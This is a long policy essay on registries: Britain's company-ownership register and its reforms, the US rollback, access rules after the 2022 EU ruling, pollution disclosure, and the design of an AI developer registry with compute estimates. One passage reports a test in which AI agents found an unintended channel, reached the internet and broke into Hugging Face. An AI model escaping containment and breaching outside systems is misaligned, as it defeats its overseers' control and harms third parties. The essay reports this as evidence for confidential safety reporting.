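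- It isn't complete, because Larkfield left the size of Smith's stake blank.
- It wasn't true even on the day of filing. Smith is the real owner's driver and does what he is told with the shares.
- It isn't current. The real owner sold Larkfield last year, and nobody updated the entry.
- It isn't consistent with other entries. Larkfield gave Smith's nationality as "Brit", so a search for British owners misses him.
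- It isn't linkable. Without an identifier, nobody can tell whether this is the John Smith whom a court has banned from running companies.

A registry's keeper can test completeness and consistency by computer, using only the database, but checking whether an entry is true or current requires outside evidence.

### Britain's open register

In June 2016 Britain opened the first register of company owners that anyone could download in full for free. The law calls these owners "people with significant control". A person qualifies by holding more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, by having the right to appoint or remove most of its board, or by otherwise exercising significant influence over it. Companies House, the national company registrar, keeps the register. For years it accepted companies' filings at face value because it lacked both the powers and the resources to question them,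 according to Global Witness' *UK government's no questions asked approach to companies*.

Coverage was good from early on. By March 2018, 87% of active companies, or about 3.6 million, had named at least one owner, and many of the others had a valid reason not to. Companies House put non-compliance at about 1.5% of active companies. Global Witness, an anti-corruption campaign group, thought the true figure was probably far higher, because Companies House mainly counted companies that had filed nothing and did not count those that had filed a false name.

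### What the audits found

Global Witness' *What Does the UK Beneficial Ownership Data Show Us?* describes what thirty volunteer data scientists found when they spent a weekend in late 2016 going through the first 1.3 million companies' filings to the UK register. The filings recorded British nationality in more than 500 ways, including "Cornish" for ten owners. They listed 2,160 owners as born in 2016, probably because someone had typed the current year by mistake, and others as born in 9988. Almost 3,000 companies named a company with a tax haven address as their owner, which the rules don't allow. The volunteers could not tell whether anyone had lied in the filings.

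Global Witness then ran two larger audits. The figures for 2019 come from Global Witness' *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks*.

| Companies that | 2018 | 2019 | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that they have no controlling owner | 335,010 | 336,224 | Legal if nobody passes the 25% mark or has control in another way |
| Name a foreign company that is unlikely to qualify | 10,150 | 8,872 | Misunderstanding, or hiding the owner abroad |
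| Have an owner who controls over 100 companies | over 9,000 | 6,711 | A busy investor, or a nominee standing in for someone else |
| Belong to a circle of companies that own each other | 328 | 487 | A false entry, or an illegal shareholding |

Only the circles are certain to involve something wrong, and they are a tiny share of about four million companies. But their rarity is weak evidence that the register was accurate, because a false name with a plausible birth date would pass all of these tests.

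Statements that a company has no owner are the hardest to interpret. Most are probably honest, since a company with five equal shareholders has nobody who holds more than 25%. At addresses shared by more than 100 companies, an average of 3% of companies made this statement, but at one business centre in Leeds, 95% of the 1,157 companies did. A man with convictions for fraud and tax evasion was a director of 761 companies that said they had no owner. That is a good reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that any of the statements was false.

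Some of these statements were false. In 2017 a property company part-owned by Jeremy Hunt, then a cabinet minister, stated that it had no controlling owner, although he and his wife each held more than 25%. His spokesman blamed an accountant's mistake, and Global Witness did not allege anything worse. Journalists, not the registrar, exposed the error.

The Ukrainian lender PrivatBank accuses its former owners of siphoning off about $1.7 billion through three British companies, which the former owners deny. In 2017 all three companies stated that they had reason to believe nobody controlled them. Two of them named an owner in early 2018, after a London judge had frozen the former owners' assets.

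A company can also name a real person who is not the owner. Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies fail to declare their beneficial owner* gives the example of an oligarch who owns a British company through a Panamanian one, whose shares are in his personal chef's name. The register should show the oligarch, but some companies list someone like the chef instead, often an employee.

Researchers have since looked for stand-ins by searching for unusual patterns. Tax Justice Network's *Uncovering hidden power in the UK's PSC register* (2025) covers about 5.2 million owners and 6.1 million entities. Open Ownership's *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* found one person recorded as the owner of 1,296 entities. Earlier investigations had linked him to an agent that sells "shelf companies", which are dormant companies kept for resale. Each of his entries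 may be accurate until the agent sells the company, then become outdated if nobody files the change.

All of these groups needed to download the whole register. Outsiders have not been able to count on doing that in the European Union since a 2022 court ruling on public access.

### The 2023 reform, step by step

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave the registrar the objective of ensuring that the register is accurate and contains everything it should. It also supplied the powers to pursue that objective, which came into use gradually. Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* sets out the timetable:

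1. From March 2024, Companies House could query and reject suspicious filings, remove false information more easily, and share data with the police and other agencies.
2. From October 2024, it could impose fines.
3. From March 2025, accountants, solicitors and company formation agents could apply to check identities on behalf of their clients, if they were already under money laundering supervision. Companies House could also close a company faster if someone had set it up on a false basis.
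4. From April 2025, directors and owners could verify their identities voluntarily.
5. From 18 November 2025, verification became compulsory for new directors and owners. Existing ones had deadlines spread over the following 12 months.

People who file documents for a company won't have to verify their own identity until November 2027 at the earliest.

A person verifies their identity through the government's online login or an authorised agent and receives a personal code, which they attach to each role they hold. This gives Companies House the identifier that the 2016 volunteers lacked, so it can now tell whether the John Smiths at two companies are the same person.

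A company confirms its directors' identity verification codes in its annual confirmation statement, but owners must supply theirs in a separate 14-day window. For an owner born on 24 February, for example, the window ran from 1 to 14 February, according to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026). Someone who both owns and directs a company must therefore supply the code twice. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports in *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* that people easily overlook the second step.

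*Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that 55% of directors but only 42% of owners had given Companies House a verified identity by the end of June 2026. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that by 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement. The 88.1% figure doesn't separate directors from owners, and owners matter more for an ownership register.

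Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 12 million verified roles, over 75,000 corrections to personal data (about 0.6% of the verified roles) and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for owners. Names and birth dates were therefore probably mostly right among the people who came forward, though those are the people least likely to have lied.

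The removals are better evidence of how much false information the register held. By March 2026 Companies House had taken down 151,000 misused office addresses and 95,200 owners' addresses, and had redacted 77,900 incorporation documents that used someone's personal data without consent, according to its *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026). These figures don't give an error rate for the whole register, which would require checking a random sample of entries against the facts.

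The deadline also prompted companies to update their own entries. In the week before verification became compulsory, Companies House accepted 15,300 changes to owners' details, 62% more than a year earlier. Applications to close companies rose by 24% over the following months. Some of those companies may have been shams and others forgotten, but the totals don't show how many were of each kind.

### A ladder of checks

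A keeper can check entries in several ways, which cost more as they go further from the database.

| Check | What the keeper does | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Rejects blank, impossible or non-standard answers | A birth year of 9988, or 500 spellings of "British" | Any plausible lie |
| Identity | Makes the named person prove who they are | Invented people, and names used without consent | Real people standing in for the owner |
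| Match with a second source | Compares the entry with tax records, court bans or foreign registers | Contradictions, and facts that have changed since filing | The same lie told in both places |
| Audit | Demands documents and confirms them with third parties | Forged accounts, and shareholdings that don't add up | Secret agreements, and papers that an accomplice vouches for |
| Inspection | Sends someone to look | Offices and businesses that don't exist | Anything invisible on site, including who really owns the company |

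Format checks cost almost nothing once the software exists. After the early audits, Companies House replaced free text with menus and age prompts in its form for new companies. Identity checks are free for people who use the government's service, but 6 to 7 million people have to spend time on them.

Matching depends on identifiers. In 2016 the volunteers found 76 owners who shared a name and birth date with someone on the US sanctions list, but they couldn't be certain that any of them was the same person. Matching works better for companies, which usually have a registration number, and issuers of the Legal Entity Identifier rely on matching. Companies House also keeps a register of foreign entities that own British property, and has marked 339 of them as dissolved or otherwise defunct in their home countries. A format check would not have found those entries, because they were correctly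 formatted but out of date.

Auditing registry entries can expose false filings that look plausible. Five companies with shared addresses and directors filed accounts claiming turnovers of up to £642 million, though they had no genuine business. They named reputable accountants as their auditors without the accountants' knowledge, so a phone call to one of the accountants would have revealed the deception. Companies House can now compel a company to answer a formal query. Depending on the reply, it can correct or annotate the entry, prosecute, or begin closing the company.

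A "business factory" of three linked firms helped to register more than 11,000 companies, mainly for clients based in China. Inspection found that many of the companies were registered at a single address where the post was piling up, and that thousands had no real presence in Britain. The High Court shut the three firms down.

The British register has 5.5 million companies, too many to inspect them all, so the registrar has to choose which ones to check. Global Witness scored companies on warning signs, such as an owner banned from being a director or an address shared with a company suspected of money laundering. Only 2,682 companies had three or more of these signs, few enough for a team of investigators to work through. The scoring would miss a criminal who avoided every sign.

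A registry of frontier AI developers would have a few dozen registrants, so its operator could audit all of them. Identity checks would add little because the firms are already well known. False entries would more likely concern the size of a training run or the number of chips in a building. An inspector can count the chips, but checking the size of a training run requires a second source or an audit.

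### Do checks only trouble honest people?

A common objection to checks at filing is that honest firms comply while a determined liar hires a stand-in with a real passport. British enforcement so far gives this some support. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that Companies House sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026. The first convictions for identity verification offences came that September, according to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). A court fined three directors between £80 and £307. Two had verified after the deadline but before the hearing, and the third had let an unverified colleague carry on as a director. All three had also filed late, but none of the convictions was for fraud.

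Companies House lists front directors and complicit agents among the common ways of abusing the register. By March 2026 it had suspended 74 authorised agents and removed another 56 from its list. An identity check is worthless if a complicit agent vouches for the client. Even when the agent is honest, a front director, such as an oligarch's chef, could pass the check using their real identity.

The burden on honest people seems to be small, however. In a survey for Companies House, 90% of those who completed the identity check found it easy, although that figure excludes anyone who gave up. Many liars may also not be very determined. Using a stranger's address was easy when nobody checked, which is probably why so many people did it.

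Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* offers some evidence that the checks are stopping people like this. The firm, which sells compliance software, found 52,397 companies whose confirmation statements were well overdue on 1 September 2026 and had not been similarly late a year earlier. A company can't file the statement until every director has verified their identity. About a quarter filed within three weeks, so they had only been slow. But 33,675 still had at least one director who showed no sign of having verified anywhere. Some of those directors may not exist. Shareflo accepts that its data doesn't establish fraud at any particular company, and many small firms are simply badly run.

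Identity checks also make lying harder, even for someone who can get round them. A criminal who wants a thousand sham companies now has to recruit real people. Using one recruit for all of them would stand out in the data, while using a different recruit for each would be expensive and create a thousand potential witnesses. This only works if somebody searches the register for people with improbable numbers of companies and follows up.

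Requiring firms to name their owners may drive some people away even if nobody checks the names. In June 2017 the UK extended this duty to Scottish limited partnerships, a type of firm that money launderers had used heavily. By the last quarter of that year, new registrations were 80% below their 2015 peak. Scandals in the press may have caused part of the drop, and some launderers presumably moved to other kinds of company, so the drop doesn't measure how much crime the register prevented.

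### How the American duty ended

The United States dropped ownership reporting for domestic companies, citing the burden on businesses. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 had required companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. FinCEN exempted domestic companies through an interim rule in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the duty a "burdensome reporting requirement for millions of law-abiding business owners", according to Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the country must still report their foreign owners.

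The exemption first made the data less accurate, because most of the reports in the database came from companies that no longer had to correct them after a sale of shares or a change of address. FinCEN has now announced that it will delete what US persons reported. Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* describes this as a one-time deletion in coordination with the National Archives.

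An act of Congress was therefore not enough to keep the registry going, because the agency that ran it could exempt almost everyone by changing a rule. The act is still law, and Butler Snow's *FinCEN finalizes changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* says this is "not necessarily" the end of the matter for domestic companies. But a future administration that wanted to restore the registry would have to collect the deleted information again.

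The American case is weak evidence that ownership registries in general don't last. The British one has run for ten years, and Parliament has strengthened it. By the government's own account, the American registry failed because of the burden it put on business, not because of poor accuracy. Better checks would have added to that burden.

The difference may be due to how many people rely on the data. Banks, credit agencies and ordinary customers use the British companies register every day, and the government values its data at £1 billion to £3 billion a year. The American ownership database was closed to the public and had few users. But the number of users may not explain the difference, because Britain also had a long-established companies register to build on, whereas American firms faced a new federal form.

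## Public access: who reads a registry and what for

Whether a registry exists, who may read it and whether anyone acts on it are separate matters, although comparing the British and American ownership registries might suggest that opening a registry gets it used. US tax investigators regularly use banks' cash reports, which are closed to the public, and more than a million Legal Entity Identifiers have lapsed in a registry that anyone can read.

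### Why some disclosures change behaviour

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen American and international policies that make organisations publish facts about themselves, such as nutrition labels and school report cards. The information was often incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people meant to use it.

They explain this by a chain of reactions they call the action cycle. Suppose a city makes restaurants post a hygiene grade on the door. A diner sees a C and eats elsewhere. The owner notices the empty tables and cleans the kitchen. If the city kept the grades in a file at the town hall instead, hardly any diners would check them, and the owner would have little reason to clean.

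Fung and colleagues therefore set two conditions. Readers have to use the information in decisions they already make, and the organisations that disclose it have to consider readers' reactions when making their own decisions. Publishing a registry online does not by itself meet either condition.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, is a well-studied example of a public registry. US factories that make, process or use listed chemicals above certain quantities must report each year how much they release into the air, water and soil. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must publish the reports. The country had no such record before the inventory.

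The first figures came out in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that the more pollution a company had reported, the more likely newspapers were to write about it. Nearly three-quarters of the reported pollution came from publicly traded companies. On the day of publication, reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value, after adjusting for market movements. In the filing inequality, that loss is part of e, the cost of being seen.

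A fall in share prices shows that investors reacted, but not that companies changed their behavior. There is some evidence that they did, because the companies whose shares fell most later reported lower releases at their own sites. Across all factories, reported emissions fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999.

It is harder to tell whether pollution fell as much, because the factories supply the figures themselves. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the readings. It also tested the first digits of the numbers against Benford's law, a pattern in many sets of naturally varying numbers where about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. If the monitor readings follow that pattern and the factories' reports don't, some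 factories have probably guessed or invented their figures.

Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, used Benford's law to examine lead reports before and after a change in regulation, and found evidence that the reports became more accurate. The two papers are compatible, since factories could have exaggerated their early cuts and reported more carefully later. But neither method can settle whether a particular factory's report is true, because monitors also pick up pollution from other sources and a false number can begin with any digit.

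Some errors remain in public data until a reader investigates them. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, sent a reporter to investigate an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, and the alarming figures behind it turned out to be wrong. Anyone could have found those figures on the EPA's website, but there had been no public outcry or enforcement.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary households use the inventory. Earlier work found no effect on households, but the economist Sanders found that people changed their beliefs about local pollution when the EPA added new data. Newspapers or estate agents may have passed the news on, so his finding doesn't show that many households opened the database.

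Readers also have less influence than registrants over what a registry contains, because a few firms bear the cost of filing while many people each benefit a little. In December 2006 the EPA let more factories file a simpler form to reduce their burden. GAO's *EPA Actions Could Reduce Environmental Information Available to Many Communities* examined what the public could lose. Congress reversed the change in 2009.

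### The 2022 ruling on company owners

In Europe, the main argument over access has been about privacy. A 2015 directive let members of the public see registers of company owners only if they could show a "legitimate interest". A 2018 directive dropped that condition, according to Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). A company and an owner in Luxembourg then asked the national registrar to restrict access to their information, and sued when it refused.

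The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down general public access on 22 November 2022. In its press release, *Anti-money-laundering directive* (2022), the court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify a serious intrusion into private life, and that public access could help. It objected that an unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's finances, then keep the data and pass it on. The 2015 rule had intruded less, and the court found that the added benefits of the 2018 rule did not justify the greater intrusion. The European Commission had argued that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the judges did not think this justified giving everyone access.

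Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their company ownership registers to the public within days of the ECJ ruling, according to The Irish Times' *ECJ ruling on company ownership branded a ‘setback’ in fight against crime* (2022). Ireland shut out banks as well on 28 November and let them back in on 22 December.

Ireland's Register of Beneficial Ownership (RBO) publishes unusually detailed figures on its readers. The table combines figures from its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026). "Obliged firms" are banks and other businesses that must check their customers for money laundering.

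| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that had filed, at year end | 86.2% | 88.2% | 89.2% |
| Searches by obliged firms | 130,596 | 156,531 | 164,815 |
| Searches by authorities | 1,016 | 301 | 480 |
| Errors reported by obliged firms | 2,168 | 2,265 | 2,592 |
| Errors reported by authorities | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Companies evidently kept filing after the public lost access. It is less clear whether people read fewer reports. Transactions for ownership reports fell by 70%, from 61,156 in 2022 to 18,568 in 2023, which RBO attributes to the ruling. But revenue fell by only about 1%, to roughly €400,000. Reports cost €2.50 each, so buyers probably got nearly as many as before, in fewer and larger orders.

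Use of the Irish registry held up because the law made checking it part of a bank's decision to take on a customer. Since April 2021, a bank has had to look up a company before accepting it, and must tell the registrar if the entry looks wrong. This requirement is close to what Fung and colleagues recommend, and it also improves accuracy. In 2025, firms with this duty reported about one error for every 64 searches. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, describes systems in which readers supply some of the information, and the Irish error reports are a modest example. The authorities, including the police and the tax agency, can see every field, but they made far fewer searches than the banks and reported almost no errors.

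Journalists and campaigners lost much more access. RBO received one application based on legitimate interest in 2024 and seven in 2025, and approved none. RBO requires applicants to show that the company has links to someone convicted of money laundering or terrorist financing, or holds assets in a high-risk country. Investigators often need the register to find that out.

Transparency International tried to get access to beneficial ownership registers in 14 EU countries for its report *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*. Sweden granted access at once, France and Austria took about 20 days, and Hungary refused after four months. By autumn 2025, Germany had not answered a request made in March. Most of the countries gave access one company at a time. That is a poor substitute for an open register, because users interviewed for Open Ownership's *Understanding beneficial ownership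 data use* said that searching by an owner's name was extremely useful in almost every case. A journalist who suspects a politician of hiding money usually doesn't know which companies to ask about.

Before the ruling, reporters on the OpenLux investigation used Luxembourg's open register to find hidden companies belonging to Italian mafia figures, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Public Beneficial Ownership*. One search of that kind may matter more than thousands of routine checks by banks, so the searches of the Irish register don't show how much such readers contribute. Official readers can also depend on public access indirectly. Open Ownership's *Use and impact of public beneficial ownership registers* describes how banks and government agencies in Denmark rely on commercial search tools built on the open data.

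EU lawmakers responded in 2024 with a directive that presumes journalists, campaigners and academics have a legitimate interest if their work concerns money laundering or related crimes. Member states had until July 2026 to start answering applications within 12 working days and letting approved applicants search freely.

Many registries couldn't produce a table like Ireland's. *Public registers, their accessibility and data protection law*, a study for WODC, the Dutch government's justice research centre, looked at 13 public registers. It concluded that two should not be public at all and that the other eleven kept inadequate records of who consulted them. The register of couples' property agreements received about 490,000 requests in 2023, but nobody can tell whether they came from the general public or mostly from notaries.

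### Who would read an AI registry

The likely readers of an AI registry would be making quite different decisions, so they would need different fields.

| Reader | A decision the registry could inform | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Which rules apply to a developer, and whom to call in an emergency | Legal name, contact, training compute, models in internal use |
| Safety researcher | What to test, and whether an old result still applies | Exact model version, release date, safeguards, earlier test results |
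| Business customer | Whether to buy, keep or replace a model | Exact version, permitted uses, known faults, withdrawal date |
| Journalist | Whether a firm has missed a filing or changed its account | Names of all registrants, filing dates, old versions of entries |
| Rival state | Where to direct its spies, hackers or own spending | Chip numbers, sites, security arrangements, training methods |

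Much of what the first four readers need would be harmless to publish. A model version and a release date are no secret once a product is on sale. Old versions of entries are easy to overlook. Transparency International found that none of the ownership registers it could access supplied historical data. Without old versions, a journalist can't tell that a developer has quietly deleted a safeguard from its entry.

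Business customers could become the most regular readers, but probably only if someone gives them a reason to look. A hospital or government department could require its purchasing staff to check a model's entry before signing a contract, much as Irish banks check a company. People who use a chatbot at home are unlikely to consult a registry.

### What outside databases cover

Readers can already get some of these fields from Epoch AI's lists of notable models. The compute estimates there depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive developer's newest model may have a very rough estimate or none. The lists also omit most models that companies use only internally.

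Epoch AI also lists large computing clusters, and estimates that its list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total cluster capacity in early 2025. In November 2025 it added a database of the largest AI data centres, based on evidence such as satellite images and building permits. Cooling equipment on a roof indicates roughly how much power a building can use, but not which model its chips are training.

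The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on how much they publish about their main models. The average score across 13 companies was 40 out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed both the questions and the set of companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, training compute and what happens once people use their models.

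The index's researchers assess whether a company has disclosed something but can't audit most of what it discloses, so a high score doesn't prove that the disclosures are accurate. A low score matters to a company only if customers, investors or officials treat the company differently because of it.

### Which fields should stay confidential

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some fields out of public view. A competitor could use the exact size of a training run to work out how much it would have to spend to catch up, and a description of unreleased models could reveal a company's plans. Publishing where power lines enter a data centre and how guards control access would help a saboteur or a thief who wanted the model's weights.

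But companies also have an incentive to call embarrassing facts trade secrets. Withholding the address of a huge data centre achieves little if the address is in a planning application and the building is visible in satellite images. A registry's keeper could ask whether a rival would learn anything from publication that it couldn't already find out easily.

The 2022 ruling gives AI developers limited help here because the court was protecting the private lives of individual owners, and a model's release date or training compute is not personal data. But the court's point that readers can copy published data and keep it indefinitely also applies to AI registries. A registry keeper can always open a closed field later, but it can't take back a sensitive field it published by mistake.

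The usual compromise is tiered access, in which different readers see different parts of an entry. Ireland's register works this way, and an AI registry could do the same.

| Readers | What they see in Ireland's register | What they might see in an AI registry |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities | Everything, including owners' home addresses and full birth dates | Everything, including exact compute, sites and unreleased models |
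| Approved readers | Owners' names, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and stake | Test results, safeguards and a broad range for compute |
| The public | The company and how many owners it has filed | Developer, model version, release date and whether the entry is up to date |

Even Ireland's limited public tier is useful, because anyone can see that a company hasn't filed details of its owners and report it. The RBO received 515 reports of missing filings in 2025, though it doesn't break down who sent them. A registry of AI developers could likewise show which developers haven't filed, without publishing anything sensitive.

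The middle tier is the hardest to get right, as the Irish refusals show. If officials judge each request separately, narrow criteria or slow replies can leave the tier with no readers. Transparency International's *Legitimate interest 2.0* points to Luxembourg, where journalists receive a digital token that lets them use the register. For AI, a registry's keeper could approve universities and established testing groups once, on condition that they protect what they read. The keeper could also publish the number of applications it refuses.

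### Sharing New York's confidential reports

Authorities in different places may also need to read the same entry. New York's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules under the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, and enforce them from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department mainly regulates banks and insurers and has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade.

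*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes giving other states access to confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Narayan argues that some of the most serious risks may arise before a model's release, because developers often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. His example is a July 2026 test of OpenAI's AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model. To measure what the agents could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards against hacking. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

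That example strongly supports confidential reporting, because a public list of released models would have omitted the research model and an outside database could hardly have included it. Using an existing platform would also be quicker than persuading every state legislature to pass its own law.

However, access alone wouldn't give other states a use for the reports. Half of the agencies in FinCEN's pilot have stopped taking part. A state with no AI law and no specialist staff might read about a dangerous internal model and have no power to act. Each additional office also raises the risk of a leak, which could make developers more guarded in what they write. New York could start with California, whose law closely matches its own, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and whose officials already receive incident reports from developers.

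## What to register: developers, models, training runs or machines

A registry of frontier AI could list developers, their models, the training runs that produce those models, or the chips and data centres that do the computing. New York chose to list developers, while the EU attaches its duties to models.

The keeper of a registry has to be able to count the things it registers, or nobody can calculate its coverage. Those things also have to stay the same long enough that an identifier still refers to the same thing a year later. It helps if someone other than the registrant can observe them, because otherwise the keeper has only self-declared data. Aircraft engines meet all three conditions, but the candidates in AI meet only some of them.

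### Developers and models

Frontier developers are easy to count. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. These companies have legal names, usually outlast their models, and sell products under their own brands. The main difficulty is deciding which companies to treat as one developer, since a group might train a model in one subsidiary and sell it through another. The New York State Legislature addressed this by counting the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control) in its definition of a large developer.

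A list of developers wouldn't identify particular model versions, but it's much harder to define a single model than a single developer. Developers keep training models after release, sell them in several sizes and combine them with each other. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a company builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. Pre-training is the main run, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

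This definition would give a registry long-lasting identifiers, but a single entry could cover very different versions. A developer could release one version in January and a far more capable one in October, both from the same pre-training run, and the January safety tests might not apply to the October version. Each entry would also need version numbers.

New York's duty to publish a report on a new frontier model also applies to each "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is big enough to report, so two developers could make the same change and only one of them report it.

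Outsiders can see which models a company has released, but they often can't tell which ones a compute threshold covers. The Commission uses 10^23 operations as a rough lower limit for general-purpose models. In July 2025 The Stack reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that limit and another 126 that might be. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 is also uncertain. It includes Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25, but Epoch inferred that figure from the model's test scores, so it can't be used to check whether training compute predicts ability.

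### Estimating the size of a training run

A training run has a clearer beginning than a model version. Developers have to plan a large run and set aside chips for it, so they know roughly how big it will be. A registry's keeper can therefore ask for an entry before the model exists. But outsiders see very little of a run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them.

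Anyone who knows the size of a language model and of its training data can estimate the computation with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, which are words or parts of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

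Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, where the law presumes that a model is advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", and below New York's threshold of 10^26. Meta reported a similar figure, 3.8 × 10^25, for its model Llama 3.1-405B, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

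The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token, but many models use only some of them for each one. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training would take about a tenth as many operations, or 3.6 × 10^24. The model would then be below the EU's threshold even though it has the same number of parameters.

A developer can also work from the hardware:

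C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H each chip's top speed and U the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission puts the top speed of an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second, so a chip working at about 40% of that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together, 100,000 such chips do 4 × 10^19. They would reach New York's threshold in

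10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The same chips would pass the EU's threshold in just under three days and finish the 3.6 × 10^25 run in a little over ten days.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. That margin doesn't affect the model in the example, but it matters near the threshold. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

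### Chips and clusters

Machines are the easiest to see from outside, and outsiders can also estimate how many chips manufacturers ship. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more than in the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because more of them were newer and faster. A registry therefore has to record the type of chip as well as the quantity.

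A cluster, a group of chips linked to work together, also needs a definition. The 2023 US order, since revoked, required both a top speed above 10^20 operations a second and network connections above 100 gigabits a second. With the 16-bit numbers common in training, the 100,000 H100s in the example have a combined top speed of 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second, just under that limit. With 8-bit numbers they are about twice as fast, which would put them well over it.

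Developers can also spread a training run over many sites, so a registry of only the largest data centres could miss some of the hardware. Rahman proposes registering clusters that exceed a threshold for throughput (operations per second), memory on their AI chips, or both.

A list of machines doesn't show how they are used, because the same chips can be used to train a model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. Linking chips to particular training runs takes compute accounting, which compares declared workloads with what the chips could have done.

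### Later training and altered open-weight models

A registry that took a single entry at release would miss later training that pushes a model over a legal threshold. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, releases it, and later adds 1.5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. New York also counts later training by the same developer. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers in mid-2025 put training after the main run at 10% to 20% of a model's total compute, and many expected that share to grow.

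The rules are more complicated when a different company does the later training. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that does so becomes responsible for the altered model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.6 × 10^25 model, the cutoff is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model in the systemic-risk class. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large. New York's definition of a frontier developer appears to be narrower still, since the company must itself have used, or intend to use, about 10^26 operations.

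These rules spare small firms and hobbyists from filing. But compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's safety, because a modification that uses little compute can matter more than one that uses a lot. One remedy would be for a modified model's registry entry to include the identifier of the model it came from, so that a fault in the original could be traced to the models derived from it.

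### Models trained on another model's output

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student is often smaller. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens, and a student with 20 billion parameters trains on all of them. Writing a token takes the teacher about two operations per parameter, because its parameters don't change. The student's total then depends heavily on which operations the rules count.

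| What counts | Running total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Writing the 10 trillion tokens | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Writing 2 trillion more tokens that the developer threw away | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 4.7 × 10^25 | Yes |

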